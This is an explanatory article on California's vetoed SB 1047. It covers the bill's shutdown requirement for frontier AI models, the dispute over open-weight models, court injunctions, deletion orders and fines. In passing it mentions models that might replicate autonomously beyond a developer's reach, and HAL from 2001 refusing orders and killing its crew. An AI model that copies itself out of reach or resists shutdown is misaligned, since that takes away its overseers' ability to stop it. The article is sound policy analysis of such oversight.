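# How supporters of California's SB 1047 defended shutdown requirements and court orders for dangerous AI models

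## The first draft and its supporters' reasons, September 2023 to April 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have set safety rules for companies training the largest and most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Most of the bill concerned testing, security and reporting. In case a model turned out to be dangerous anyway, the bill would have required developers to be able to switch it off and allowed the state Attorney General to ask a court to order it stopped or deleted.

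### From an outline to a bill

Senator Scott Wiener first published the idea behind SB 1047 in September 2023 as SB 294, an "intent bill" that stated what the legislature meant to do and invited comment but could not become law in that form. His office described the plan in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Companies at the frontier of AI would tell the state which dangers they were testing for and what they would do if they saw warning signs. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers renting enough computing power to train a frontier model. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that the outline did not define "frontier". Wiener's office wrote nothing about shutting models down.

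Wiener was already arguing for early action. He said that society had let social media spread before anyone evaluated the risks, and that repeating the mistake with AI would do far more harm. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which advised on the outline, thought that companies could remove most of the risk by looking for early signs of dangerous capabilities "and reacting appropriately". He did not specify a shutdown, though that is one obvious way to react.

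Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, gave testing before release and cybersecurity as examples of the precautions developers would have to take, and again left out shutdown. By contrast, the law firm Benesch sent clients an alert eight days after the bill's introduction, *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024), whose full headline added that the bill would require a "kill switch".

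Three organisations sponsored SB 1047. In California's legislature, a sponsor is an outside group that formally backs a bill and often helps to write it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a policy group affiliated with the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Encode Justice is a youth movement that Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 while growing up in San Jose. Revanur was 19 when she testified for the bill, as CalMatters' transcript *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records. Economic Security California Action had a different concern, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the computing power and the large models that smaller firms need. It wanted the bill's rules on fair pricing and its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

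The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 published a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The bill's supporters relied heavily on this statement. Fortune (2024) reported that Hendrycks also advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and that the Center received money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that puts much of its effort into existential risk from AI. Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator, dismissed a list of supporting groups with the words "EA just doing EA things". The funding helps to explain who organised the campaign, but it has no bearing on whether a developer ought to be able to switch off a dangerous model.

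### What the bill covered

The rules applied to a "covered model". In the March 2024 draft, this was a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or one that could be expected to perform as well as such a model. Wiener estimated that the largest models at the time used about 10^25 operations, so the rules would at first have applied to no existing model. Later drafts added cost thresholds. In the final text, a covered model was, until 2027, one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or a covered model that someone had fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

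The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", under which the March draft listed mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it; and threats of comparable severity. Later drafts added mass casualties from such cyberattacks and from models acting with little human oversight.

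An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can then run a copy, and the developer cannot switch that copy off. People in the 2024 debate usually called such models "open source".

### Three ways to stop a model

The March text contained three separate powers, which the debate often merged.

Before training a covered model, a company had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model had, or came close to having, the ability to make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. If it could, and certified this under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from the shutdown duty. Otherwise, it had to take a list of precautions before training began. *California Senate Bill SB1047* (California Legislature, 2024) required it to "implement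 the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown of the covered model". (That text dates from 8 April, but the April amendments did not change the shutdown provisions.) The company also had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan that set out, among other things, the conditions requiring a full shutdown.

Under this duty, the company would have written the conditions for shutting down a model and then had to follow its own plan, so the state would not have decided when a shutdown was required. Few companies would have been exempt at first. In its analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would likely be unable to make the safety determination for a model they had not yet trained. The committee, too, called the duty a "kill switch". Later drafts changed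 which copies of a model the switch had to reach.

The second power belonged to operators of computing clusters, which the bill defined as sets of machines linked by very fast networking, usable for training AI, and capable in theory of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, a cluster with that minimum capacity would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to verify the customer's identity, keep records for seven years, and be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly "in the event of an emergency". The bill did not define "emergency" or specify who would declare one. It required a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency, but no clause linked that guidance to shutdowns by cluster operators.

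Wiener said the customer checks would protect against "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". The same concern is a reason for the operator to have a shutdown switch, since a malicious developer is unlikely to use its own.

The bill also let the Attorney General sue if the Attorney General had reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. A judge could then issue an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it), order a full shutdown, or order the deletion of the model and its weights. The bill reserved injunctions and deletion for cases of harm or imminent danger to the public. Deletion is much harsher than a shutdown because a company can restart a model it has switched off, but deleting every copy of the weights destroys something that may have cost more than $100 million to make.

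A court order to stop a model achieves little if the company has no way to stop it, and a company that can stop its model may still refuse to. That seems a good reason to put both the shutdown requirement and the court's power in one bill, but the sponsors did not give it in the letters the committee quoted or at its hearing.

### What the sponsors told the committee

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 2 April 2024. In its letter, the Center for AI Safety relied mainly on warnings about future dangers. It cited the 2023 extinction statement, a call by American and Chinese scientists for "red lines" around risky AI development, and recent demonstrations of AI agents that wrote code and took hundreds of actions without human oversight. Its most specific evidence came from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The Center quoted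 METR's view that developers of systems more capable than Claude and GPT-4 now had to check carefully whether new models could replicate autonomously or cause catastrophic harm, because "it's no longer obvious that they won't be able to."

METR made the careful, limited claim that evaluators could no longer assume models were incapable of copying themselves or causing a catastrophe. It did not report that any model could do either. The claim directly supports testing, but it supports requiring a shutdown capability only if a model can pass a test and still be dangerous. Self-replication is also an awkward example for the bill's supporters. Everyone would want to be able to shut down a model that copied itself onto other people's machines, but the developer's shutdown capability might not reach those copies.

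Of the sponsors' statements in the committee's analysis, only Encode Justice's letter mentions shutdown. The letter listed testing before release, cybersecurity, limits on dangerous abilities, and continuous monitoring once a model is in use. On monitoring, the group wrote that developers must be ready to deal with new risks as they emerge, "including shutting down the model if necessary". Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, wrote about market concentration and prices.

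Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, had endorsed the bill when Wiener introduced it, and the committee reprinted their statements. Hinton called it "a very sensible approach" and wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio thought that AI systems beyond a certain level of capability should be "properly tested and subject to appropriate safety measures". The committee gave weight to their support, but they were endorsing the bill as a whole. Neither mentioned shutting down a model, and only Hinton's phrase "real teeth" might include court orders. Both argued for the bill at greater length in a joint letter that August.

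Nobody at the hearing discussed the shutdown duty or a court-ordered shutdown. Wiener presented the bill as light regulation, with no licences and no government approval before training or release. He said it would set clear rules on testing so that nobody released something that could, for example, shut down the power grid for six months, "and if you don't do it, then the Attorney General can sue you." Senator Roger Niello came closest to discussing off switches when he brought up HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that refuses an astronaut's order and kills the crew. Niello thought the danger was real but could not yet support the bill. The committee passed it 9 to 0.

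### The argument for having a switch

The supporters' case was roughly as follows. Larger models may have dangerous abilities that testing before release can miss, and some of the resulting harm would be permanent. A company racing its competitors may not stop voluntarily. The means of stopping a model therefore has to exist before anyone needs it. No supporter laid out the argument in this form in April 2024, and some steps have to be added to complete it.

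The bill's supporters warned that larger models could be dangerous. Wiener conceded that current models "do not yet possess hazardous capabilities", but said that safety testers had seen warning signs. He also argued for caution because average performance rises predictably with the computing power used in training, while performance on any single task is harder to predict. A developer can therefore know that its next model will be better overall without knowing which tasks will improve.

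Supporters only partly stated the argument that testing can miss hazards. Encode Justice assumed it when it wrote of risks emerging after release. The bill's drafters also assumed it when they required developers to re-examine their safeguards periodically and allow for abilities that appear only after further training. The best statement of the argument came from the witness for Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group which opposed the bill. The witness told the committee that it is "impossible to create a system devoid of potential hazards", and that parts of a model's decision-making remain unknown even to its developers. This was meant as an objection to certifying safety in advance, and it is a strong one. But it also supports requiring a shutdown capability, because developers need one when they can't identify every hazard beforehand.

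The sponsors did not say that some harms cannot be undone, though the word "extinction" implies it. Others had come close to saying so. Wiener's office argued in 2023 that policymakers could not wait until the risks had been realised, and the committee quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying that regulation that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly come too late. Both were arguing for legislating early, which is slightly different from arguing for the ability to stop a model quickly. The premise that harm cannot be undone is also stronger for some of the bill's harms than for others. Nobody can reverse mass deaths, but someone could in principle pay for a $500 million loss.

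The least supported claim in the April record is that companies might not stop themselves. The sponsors said little about it, possibly because they were also presenting the bill as modest. Encode Justice described the bill's rules as "best practices already in use by leading companies", which made it less clear why a law was needed. The Future of Life Institute, a supporter but not a sponsor, did write that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", in a passage about audits. A fuller statement appeared only in June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) opened with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They wrote that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

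A better answer was available in April, when the Judiciary Committee pointed out that seven leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The ones it listed covered testing, information-sharing and the security of model weights. None was a promise to be able to shut a model down, let alone to do so while a competitor kept running, so the bill would have required more on this point than the companies had promised.

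Even if every step of the argument is accepted, a shutdown prevents harm only if someone notices the danger in time and the switch reaches the copies doing the damage. Niello raised a version of this problem at the hearing when he said that California could pass whatever it liked and still not prevent the harm if other states and countries did nothing. Wiener replied that an international treaty would be ideal, but that California was a sensible place to start because so much AI development happens there. This is a fair reply about companies in California, but it doesn't address a dangerous model that someone trains and runs elsewhere.

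### "Imagined threats"

Chamber of Progress rejected the argument's first premise in its letter, accusing Wiener of forcing developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok", nightmare scenarios with "no basis in reality". The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that this directly contradicted public statements by industry leaders and leading academics. It cited the extinction statement, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and quoted Hinton and Bengio.

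The answer is an appeal to authority. It shows that the worry was not a fringe one and that people building the systems shared it, but not that the next generation of models would be dangerous, which nobody could prove or disprove in April 2024. An opponent could add that the big developers had their own reasons to welcome regulation, since Chamber of Progress also argued that the bill would entrench them. Wiener replied at the hearing that the group's members included Google, Meta and Amazon, so big technology companies were complaining about a bill said to favour them. The group's opposition was also qualified. Its witness allowed that the bill raised "legitimate concerns about AI development" and objected mainly to regulating models instead of their uses.

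The charge that the threats are imaginary also weakens the case for the shutdown duty less than the case for the rest of the bill. If the charge is right, a company that must certify a model's safety under penalty of perjury has lost a good deal of time and taken on legal risk for nothing. A company that must be able to turn off a model on its own servers has lost much less, because it can presumably do that already. The burden could be far greater for a developer that publishes its model's weights, and the California Chamber of Commerce's witness listed "open source development" among the group's objections that same afternoon.

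## The duty to be able to shut a model down, and the dispute over open models

The meaning of "full shutdown" determined whether a company could publish a model's weights and still comply with SB 1047. No developer of an open-weight model could obey the law if the term covered every copy, but most companies could comply fairly easily if it covered only the developer's own copies. The definition changed three times between February and August 2024. From May onwards, Wiener insisted that the term had always meant the developer's own copies.

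### "A person"

The bill as Wiener introduced it in February defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of a covered model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device within the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Elsewhere the bill defined a "person" as an individual, a company or any other nongovernmental group. Read literally, the definition required a developer to be able to stop every copy in the world except those on government machines. The 8 April text kept this definition, and "a person" was still there when the bill reached the Assembly.

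The drafters probably did not intend the definition to be read literally. They also used it for the duty on operators of computing clusters, where a literal reading would have absurdly required a cloud company to be able to switch off copies on its competitors' machines. "A person" looks more like a loose way of referring to whichever party was doing the shutting down. But the drafters were more precise in the same draft's cybersecurity clause, which required protection against weights escaping from "the developer's custody". A company deciding whether to publish a model that had been very expensive to train could not count on a court to choose the less demanding reading.

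Supporters of open models worried that only developers of closed models could meet the shutdown requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) replied on 20 May that a developer had to be able to disable a model only while it remained in the developer's possession, and "not after it is open sourced". He thought the provision was friendlier to open developers than to closed ones. On his reading it is, because a company that publishes its weights and keeps no copy running has nothing to shut down.

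Wiener also wrote that his team had "deliberately crafted" the provision so that open-source developers could comply. That was plausibly his intent, but the bill still contained the phrase "a person" on the day he wrote this.

### Two rewrites in June

The amendment of 5 June replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or "a person that operates a computing cluster". It also added an exception for models obtained under licences that the licensor neither grants at its own discretion nor negotiates separately with each party. Open licences roughly fit this description, since anyone can accept them on the same terms.

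The new wording resolved the case of the stranger's laptop but left some odd cases. It still listed cluster operators' machines without specifying whose copies on them counted. If thieves stole a model's weights and ran them on a rented cluster, the exception would not apply because they would have no licence. Read literally, the wording then required the developer to be able to stop a copy it might not know existed. The same problem arose with a customer who had negotiated its own licence and ran the model on a cluster.

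The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret as drafted" and "altogether insufficient". Redrafting the shutdown clause could not resolve its other objection, that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted these complaints in its June analysis and proposed a third definition, under which a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, a covered model itself, or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The committee counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer had no duty to shut down a copy on a stranger's machine, which it did not control. The licence exception was no longer needed and was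 removed.

The committee also said that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of the model itself. It wrote that "the open source community can rest easy", in response to a fear that people would download models with an off switch hidden inside.

The committee's rewrite also widened the duty in one respect, by removing the exemption for models that a developer had judged safe before training. The Chamber of Commerce had called the arrangement a "perpetual catch-22", and the committee agreed that it was confusing. Every developer of a covered model would now need a means of shutting it down.

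### "This was always my intent"

By then, "kill switch" had become a common name for the shutdown requirement. Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were campaigning against the bill, and some critics charged that the switch and the safety tests could amount to a "de facto ban" on open-source AI. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) called the term "kill switch" "evocative but misleading" in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the requirement applied only to models within the developer's control and that "this was always my intent". He believed that the bill had never required anything else and that the recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later that the bill as drafted would not achieve its goals and would hinder innovation and investment.

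Wiener's claim holds up well as a statement about intent. He had taken the same position in May, before either of the June amendments. Zvi Mowshowitz also read the original bill this way in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, and because he wanted a stronger bill, he had no motive to understate its reach.

The claim is weaker as a description of the text. Until 5 June the narrow reading was a reasonable inference from a badly worded definition, but the literal reading had a basis in the text too. It was also too early to call the bill "crystal clear". In the 3 July version, the words "controlled by a developer" limited derivatives but not "a covered model", which was in the same list. A reader could reach Wiener's conclusion only by combining that list with the separate definition of a derivative.

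In August, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued in Fortune that the bill's kill switch would hurt open-source development because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might later delete. But she confused the shutdown duty with the court's separate power to order deletion. In a shutdown, a business that used a model through the developer's own service could lose access, while one that had downloaded the weights could keep running its copy, so open models were the safer choice for anyone who shared Li's worry.

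Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She stressed how much AI had benefited from open source and open science, feared "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI", and pointed out that Meta had recently withheld some advanced models from Europe because of the rules there. Four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told her that she had described the shutdown provision inaccurately. He repeated that developers had to be able to shut down only the models in their possession, and said "the bill is clear" on this.

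Wiener was right about what the July text did, but he was again a little too confident about how clear it was. Later that month the legislature also added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model", so the final text applied the limit to both the original model and its derivatives.

In August, one critic was still making an objection that had been fair to the spring draft but was now out of date. On 19 August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported the critic's complaint that developers would have to halt a model "and all derivative models", although they lose control of a model once someone downloads it. The same critic described the bill as covering models of "similar performance" to those above the computing threshold, a test removed from the bill on 5 June.

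### One model in three places

Suppose the bill's final text is law and a company trains a covered model. The company keeps one copy on its own servers and runs a second on a rented computing cluster. It also publishes the weights, and a stranger downloads them and runs a third copy on their own machine.

The company would have had to be able to shut down the copy on its own servers, and no one else would have had that duty.

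The company would also have had to be able to stop the copy on the rented cluster. Earlier drafts had expressly included computers "remotely provided by agreement". The final text relied on the undefined word "controlled", but a court would very likely have found that a company controls a model it runs on rented machines. The cluster's operator might have needed a shutdown switch too. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". If the company rented less than that, perhaps just enough to answer its users' questions, only the company would have needed a switch.

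SB 1047 would generally not have required anyone to be able to shut down a stranger's copy of a company's model. The company did not control the copy, and the stranger would have counted as a developer only after fine-tuning the model heavily enough to pass the bill's thresholds for computing power and cost. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* says that the bill's author added the $10 million cost threshold to protect the open-source ecosystem, and that no government agency could change it. The one exception was that if the stranger rented computing power on a very large scale, the cloud provider would have needed to be able to shut the copy down.

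The operator's duty therefore deserved more attention than it received. It was the only shutdown duty in the bill that could still work if a model had been stolen, or if its developer was malicious or had lost control of it. The June rewrite also improved the duty by dropping the undefined condition "in the event of an emergency". The operator had to be able to cut off the machines, so it did not need to know which model was running on them or how that model worked. But the final text did not specify when an operator should do so, and the fine for a first violation could not exceed $50,000. The duty also did not cover a dangerous model running on its user's own hardware or on a modest amount of rented computing power.

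### How to switch a model off, and what else might stop

The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly but let them choose the method, such as cutting the power or revoking access to the weights. It did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours, and it did not expressly require a trial run. Each developer did have to describe in its safety and security protocol how it would meet its obligations. It had to publish the protocol with any necessary redactions and show the Attorney General the full version on request. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

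This flexibility was sensible in a law about models that did not yet exist, since a rule about particular hardware might have been obsolete within a couple of years. But the flexibility also left a good deal to the company's judgement. A developer could have built an excellent shutdown switch and then written conditions for using it so narrow that they would hardly ever apply. An audit of whether the developer followed its own protocol would not have helped much in that case.

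Suddenly shutting down a covered model might also cause some of the harm that the bill aimed to prevent, if a hospital network or an electricity supplier had come to depend on it. The final text, unlike the July version, required the developer to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown. Critical infrastructure meant systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety in California.

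The clause did not forbid disruptive shutdowns, and gave no guidance on how to weigh one danger against the other. It was also hard to reconcile with the definition of a full shutdown, which meant stopping every copy the developer controlled. Presumably a developer could have warned the hospital first, or stopped the most dangerous copies before the rest. Cluster operators had no matching duty, although cutting off a large customer's machines would stop everything the customer was running on them, dangerous or not.

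### Weights that nobody can recall

The exception for copies outside the developer's control made the law workable for open developers by exempting the copies that are hardest to stop. Mowshowitz acknowledged this when he defended the June wording against its critics, writing, "Yes, that does render the model impossible to shut down". In his view, open weights could not meet the safety need behind the rule, so their developers had received an exemption.

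Stolen weights present the same difficulty, although the developer did not choose to release them. The bill required developers to protect their models against theft, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers, and to report a theft to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, but neither measure would bring the weights back. It makes little sense to blame the shutdown clause for this, because no wording could give a developer control over a thief's computer.

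Developers choose whether to publish a model's weights. Yoshua Bengio answered the critics in a Fortune article on 15 August, arguing that developers must deal with the danger before release. Under the final text, a developer could not release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. In July, the ban covered only commercial and public use, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that this left it unclear what would happen to models that companies used in-house. The final version extended the ban to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

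Bengio's answer is right for dangers that tests can find, and it is hard to think of a better one. But much of the case for a shutdown switch was that tests miss some dangers. A developer that finds a new danger after release can turn off a closed model, but it can do very little if the weights are public. The supporters were therefore relying on both testing and a shutdown switch for closed models, but on testing alone for open ones.

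The remaining safeguard also had a known weakness. People can fine-tune an open model into something its developer never tested, so the bill required developers to assess the risks of such changes in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that they could. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It also cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the original training data. Under the June text, the original developer would have been responsible for the safety of copies that others had modified far more heavily than that, and the committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible".

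Open developers therefore had more to fear from the release ban than from the shutdown duty. The phrase "unreasonable risk" could have let a court consider that a release is permanent, so a risk that was acceptable in a closed model might be unacceptable in an open one. A June coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) warned of "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" near the frontier, and of damage to safety research that depends on open models. This was wrong about the shutdown duty, at least after the rewrites, but it was an arguable prediction about the release ban and would have become more plausible if models had grown more dangerous. In his May letter, Wiener committed to protecting the ability to open source "in the vast majority of cases", which left some cases where the bill would have stopped a developer from publishing its model.

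## What a court could order, and how the August 2024 amendments changed it

SB 1047 left the first decision about stopping a model to its developer. If the developer ignored a danger, the state's remedy was a lawsuit. Neither the Attorney General nor any agency could order a shutdown. The Attorney General had to show a judge that someone had violated the bill and ask for an order.

### Who could go to court

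Only the Attorney General could sue to enforce the safety duties. Wiener wrote in his May 2024 letter that he had rejected letting any member of the public sue under the bill. He expected the Attorney General to use the power sparingly, since the office has limited resources and must choose its cases. The first draft had required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. The version of 16 April, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), made suing optional by changing "shall commence" to "may bring".

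The final text would have given the Attorney General several sources of information about dangerous models. Developers would have had to report safety incidents and provide unredacted audits on request. Each year, a senior officer would have had to sign an assessment of the harms a model might cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail. Employees could also have warned the Attorney General about a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. But the Attorney General could have sued only over a violation, so a court could not have used the bill to act against a dangerous model that cost too little to train to count as a covered model.

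Early versions of the bill also began to prepare for the Governor to act on AI emergencies without going through the courts. The planned Frontier Model Division would have appointed a committee to advise the Governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency over AI and how to respond. The Division would also have issued guidance on what the Governor could order after such a proclamation. The bill did not list shutting down a model among those actions, and any power to order a shutdown would have come from existing emergency law.

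The July text still included the committee. The August amendments removed the Division and, it seems, the committee too. Only three of the Division's duties moved to another agency (updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors), and the final bill's official digest does not mention a committee. The Governor would have kept the same emergency powers, but without advisers who had thought in advance about when to use them.

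### "A very high bar"

The spring text let courts order both shutdown and deletion, but it allowed injunctions and deletion only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The drafters put full shutdown in a separate paragraph, alongside damages, where that condition did not literally apply. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the condition as covering shutdown too. That was the more sensible reading, since it would be odd if a judge could order a full shutdown in a case where even an ordinary injunction was not allowed.

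A later draft added a grace period. For violations before 2026, a court could not order deletion, and could order a shutdown only if the model presented an imminent threat. The 3 July version, the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, dropped the grace period for these orders and applied the same condition to shutdown, deletion and every other injunction.

Wiener defended the power in May by stressing how rarely anyone could use it. The Attorney General would have to prove that a company's behaviour posed an imminent threat to public safety, he said, and "that's a very high bar". This was accurate about one of the two grounds for an order, but the other was harm that had already happened, which the bill did not require to be catastrophic. Under the July text, "harm to property" was enough, so a model that had caused fairly modest damage might have qualified. Orders would probably still have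 been rare, but more because either the Attorney General or the judge could decline to act than because of the bill's wording.

### The condition changes places

Wiener amended the bill again in mid-August. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill, explained the changes in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would now face fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, which answered complaints about "premature enforcement". In what Calvin called a "simplification" of the rules on injunctions, the bill no longer named shutdown or deletion as remedies, and general California law would determine when a court could issue an injunction. Calvin thought this left the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

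He did not say explicitly that the amendments had removed the bill's own limit on injunctions. Section 22606 of the version that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required harm or an imminent risk for the main fine. It listed "injunctive or declaratory relief" without that condition, along with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". The July version had applied the condition to injunctions but not to the main fine.

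| | April text | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunctions in general | Only after harm or on an imminent risk | Same condition | No such condition |
| Full shutdown | Named; condition unclear | Named; same condition | Not named |
| Deletion of weights | Named; same condition | Named; same condition | Not named |
| Main fine on developers | No such condition | No such condition | Only after harm or on an imminent risk |

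On paper, the August 2024 amendments expanded the Attorney General's access to injunctions. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, described an injunction as an order for a developer "to modify or cease its behavior", which is broad enough to include shutting down a model.

Although section 22606 did not use the word "shutdown," a judge could have brought one about in at least two ways. The judge could have ordered a developer to obey the bill's ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have stopped nearly everything except training and testing. If the conditions for a full shutdown in the developer's own protocol arose and the company refused to act, the judge could also have ordered it to follow the protocol, which the bill required it to do.

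Stopping a training run would have been harder. The April text barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The final text had no equally direct ban, so the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken its protocol or failed to take reasonable care over its other precautions.

It would also have been harder for a court to act against cluster operators. The bill did not specify when they had to cut off a customer, so an operator that was able to do so but chose not to might not have violated the bill.

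The August amendments affected deletion most, probably reducing a court's power to order it in practice. A developer's lawyers would have pointed out that the legislature had removed the explicit reference to deletion, and that a shutdown already ended the immediate danger. The Attorney General could have replied that a company can restart a stored model and a thief can steal it, and that "any other relief" is a broad phrase. Still, a judge would probably have wanted to see a company defy a shutdown order, or prove unable to protect the weights, before ordering their destruction. The amendments also made the power to order a shutdown less explicit, but did not clearly reduce it.

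Regulators had gotten companies to delete models before. In 2021 the photo company Everalbum settled with the Federal Trade Commission and agreed to delete models it had developed using its customers' pictures. But that complaint was about how Everalbum had obtained and used the data. It would be quite different for a judge to order an unwilling company to destroy a $100 million model because of what the model might do.

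### Did an injunction require irreparable injury?

Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that "threaten to cause irreparable injury". This is a fair summary of the ordinary rule, but it leaves out an advantage that public bodies have.

The leading case is *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), about a company that was disposing of unauthorised waste at a site in breach of a zoning ordinance that provided for injunctions. The California Supreme Court held that when a public body enforces a rule that provides for injunctions and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that refusing an injunction would hurt the public more than granting one would hurt the defendant. A defendant can defeat this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge must then compare what each side actually stands to lose.

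In *People v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2020), the California Court of Appeal applied this test to a state law. The Attorney General and three city attorneys had sued Uber and Lyft for classifying their drivers as independent contractors. The court reasoned that when a legislature specifically provides for injunctions, it has already decided that violations cause "significant public harm". The trial judge had written in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order on People's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Related Motions* (2020) that the usual requirements "are relaxed" in such cases.

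SB 1047 also specifically provided for injunctions, so the Attorney General would have had a good argument for the same presumption and might not have needed to prove at the outset that irreparable injury was coming. The bar was probably lower than Calvin suggested, at least for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. Both cases concerned preliminary injunctions, and neither settles what the Attorney General would have had to prove for a permanent one.

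The developer would have had a second chance, because losing a major product for months could well count as grave harm. But that argument might not have succeeded. When Uber and Lyft said that the order would force them to restructure their businesses, the trial judge answered that obeying the law simply required this. A developer could make a much stronger case against deletion, because courts try to limit the damage that a mistaken preliminary order would do. A judge who wrongly shut down a model could let it run again, unless the company had deleted every copy.

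Uber and Lyft also argued that courts should be stricter about orders that require a defendant to do something than about orders to stop. The Court of Appeal accepted that orders to act get closer scrutiny, but found that it did not have to decide which kind it was reviewing. An order to build a missing shutdown switch looks like the kind that gets closer scrutiny, while an order to stop offering a dangerous model does not.

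The Uber case also shows how long an injunction can take. The Attorney General sued on 5 May 2020, asked for a preliminary injunction on 25 June and obtained one on 10 August. The judge delayed the order for ten days so that the companies could appeal, and the Court of Appeal then suspended it during the appeal, which the state won in late October. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order much faster when the danger is immediate. Even so, a lawsuit is a poor way to stop a model that is already doing damage, so supporters needed developers to be able to shut it down themselves. A court order was better suited to stopping a company that had continued despite a warning.

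### What a fine could and could not do

The main fine was capped at 10 per cent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million by that measure, roughly the minimum for a covered model, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. For a $1 billion model, they were $100 million and $300 million. The spring text had based the fine on the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, which could have produced a larger fine if a company spent heavily on things other than computing power.

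These are substantial sums, but they don't scale with the damage. A $10 million fine is 2 per cent of $500 million, the bill's threshold for a financial critical harm. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, which would have mattered more after a disaster. But money cannot compensate people who have died, and a company facing a large enough judgment may go bankrupt before paying it. A rich developer in close competition with others might also decide a fine was worth paying. An injunction takes that choice away, because a company that defies one is in contempt of court.

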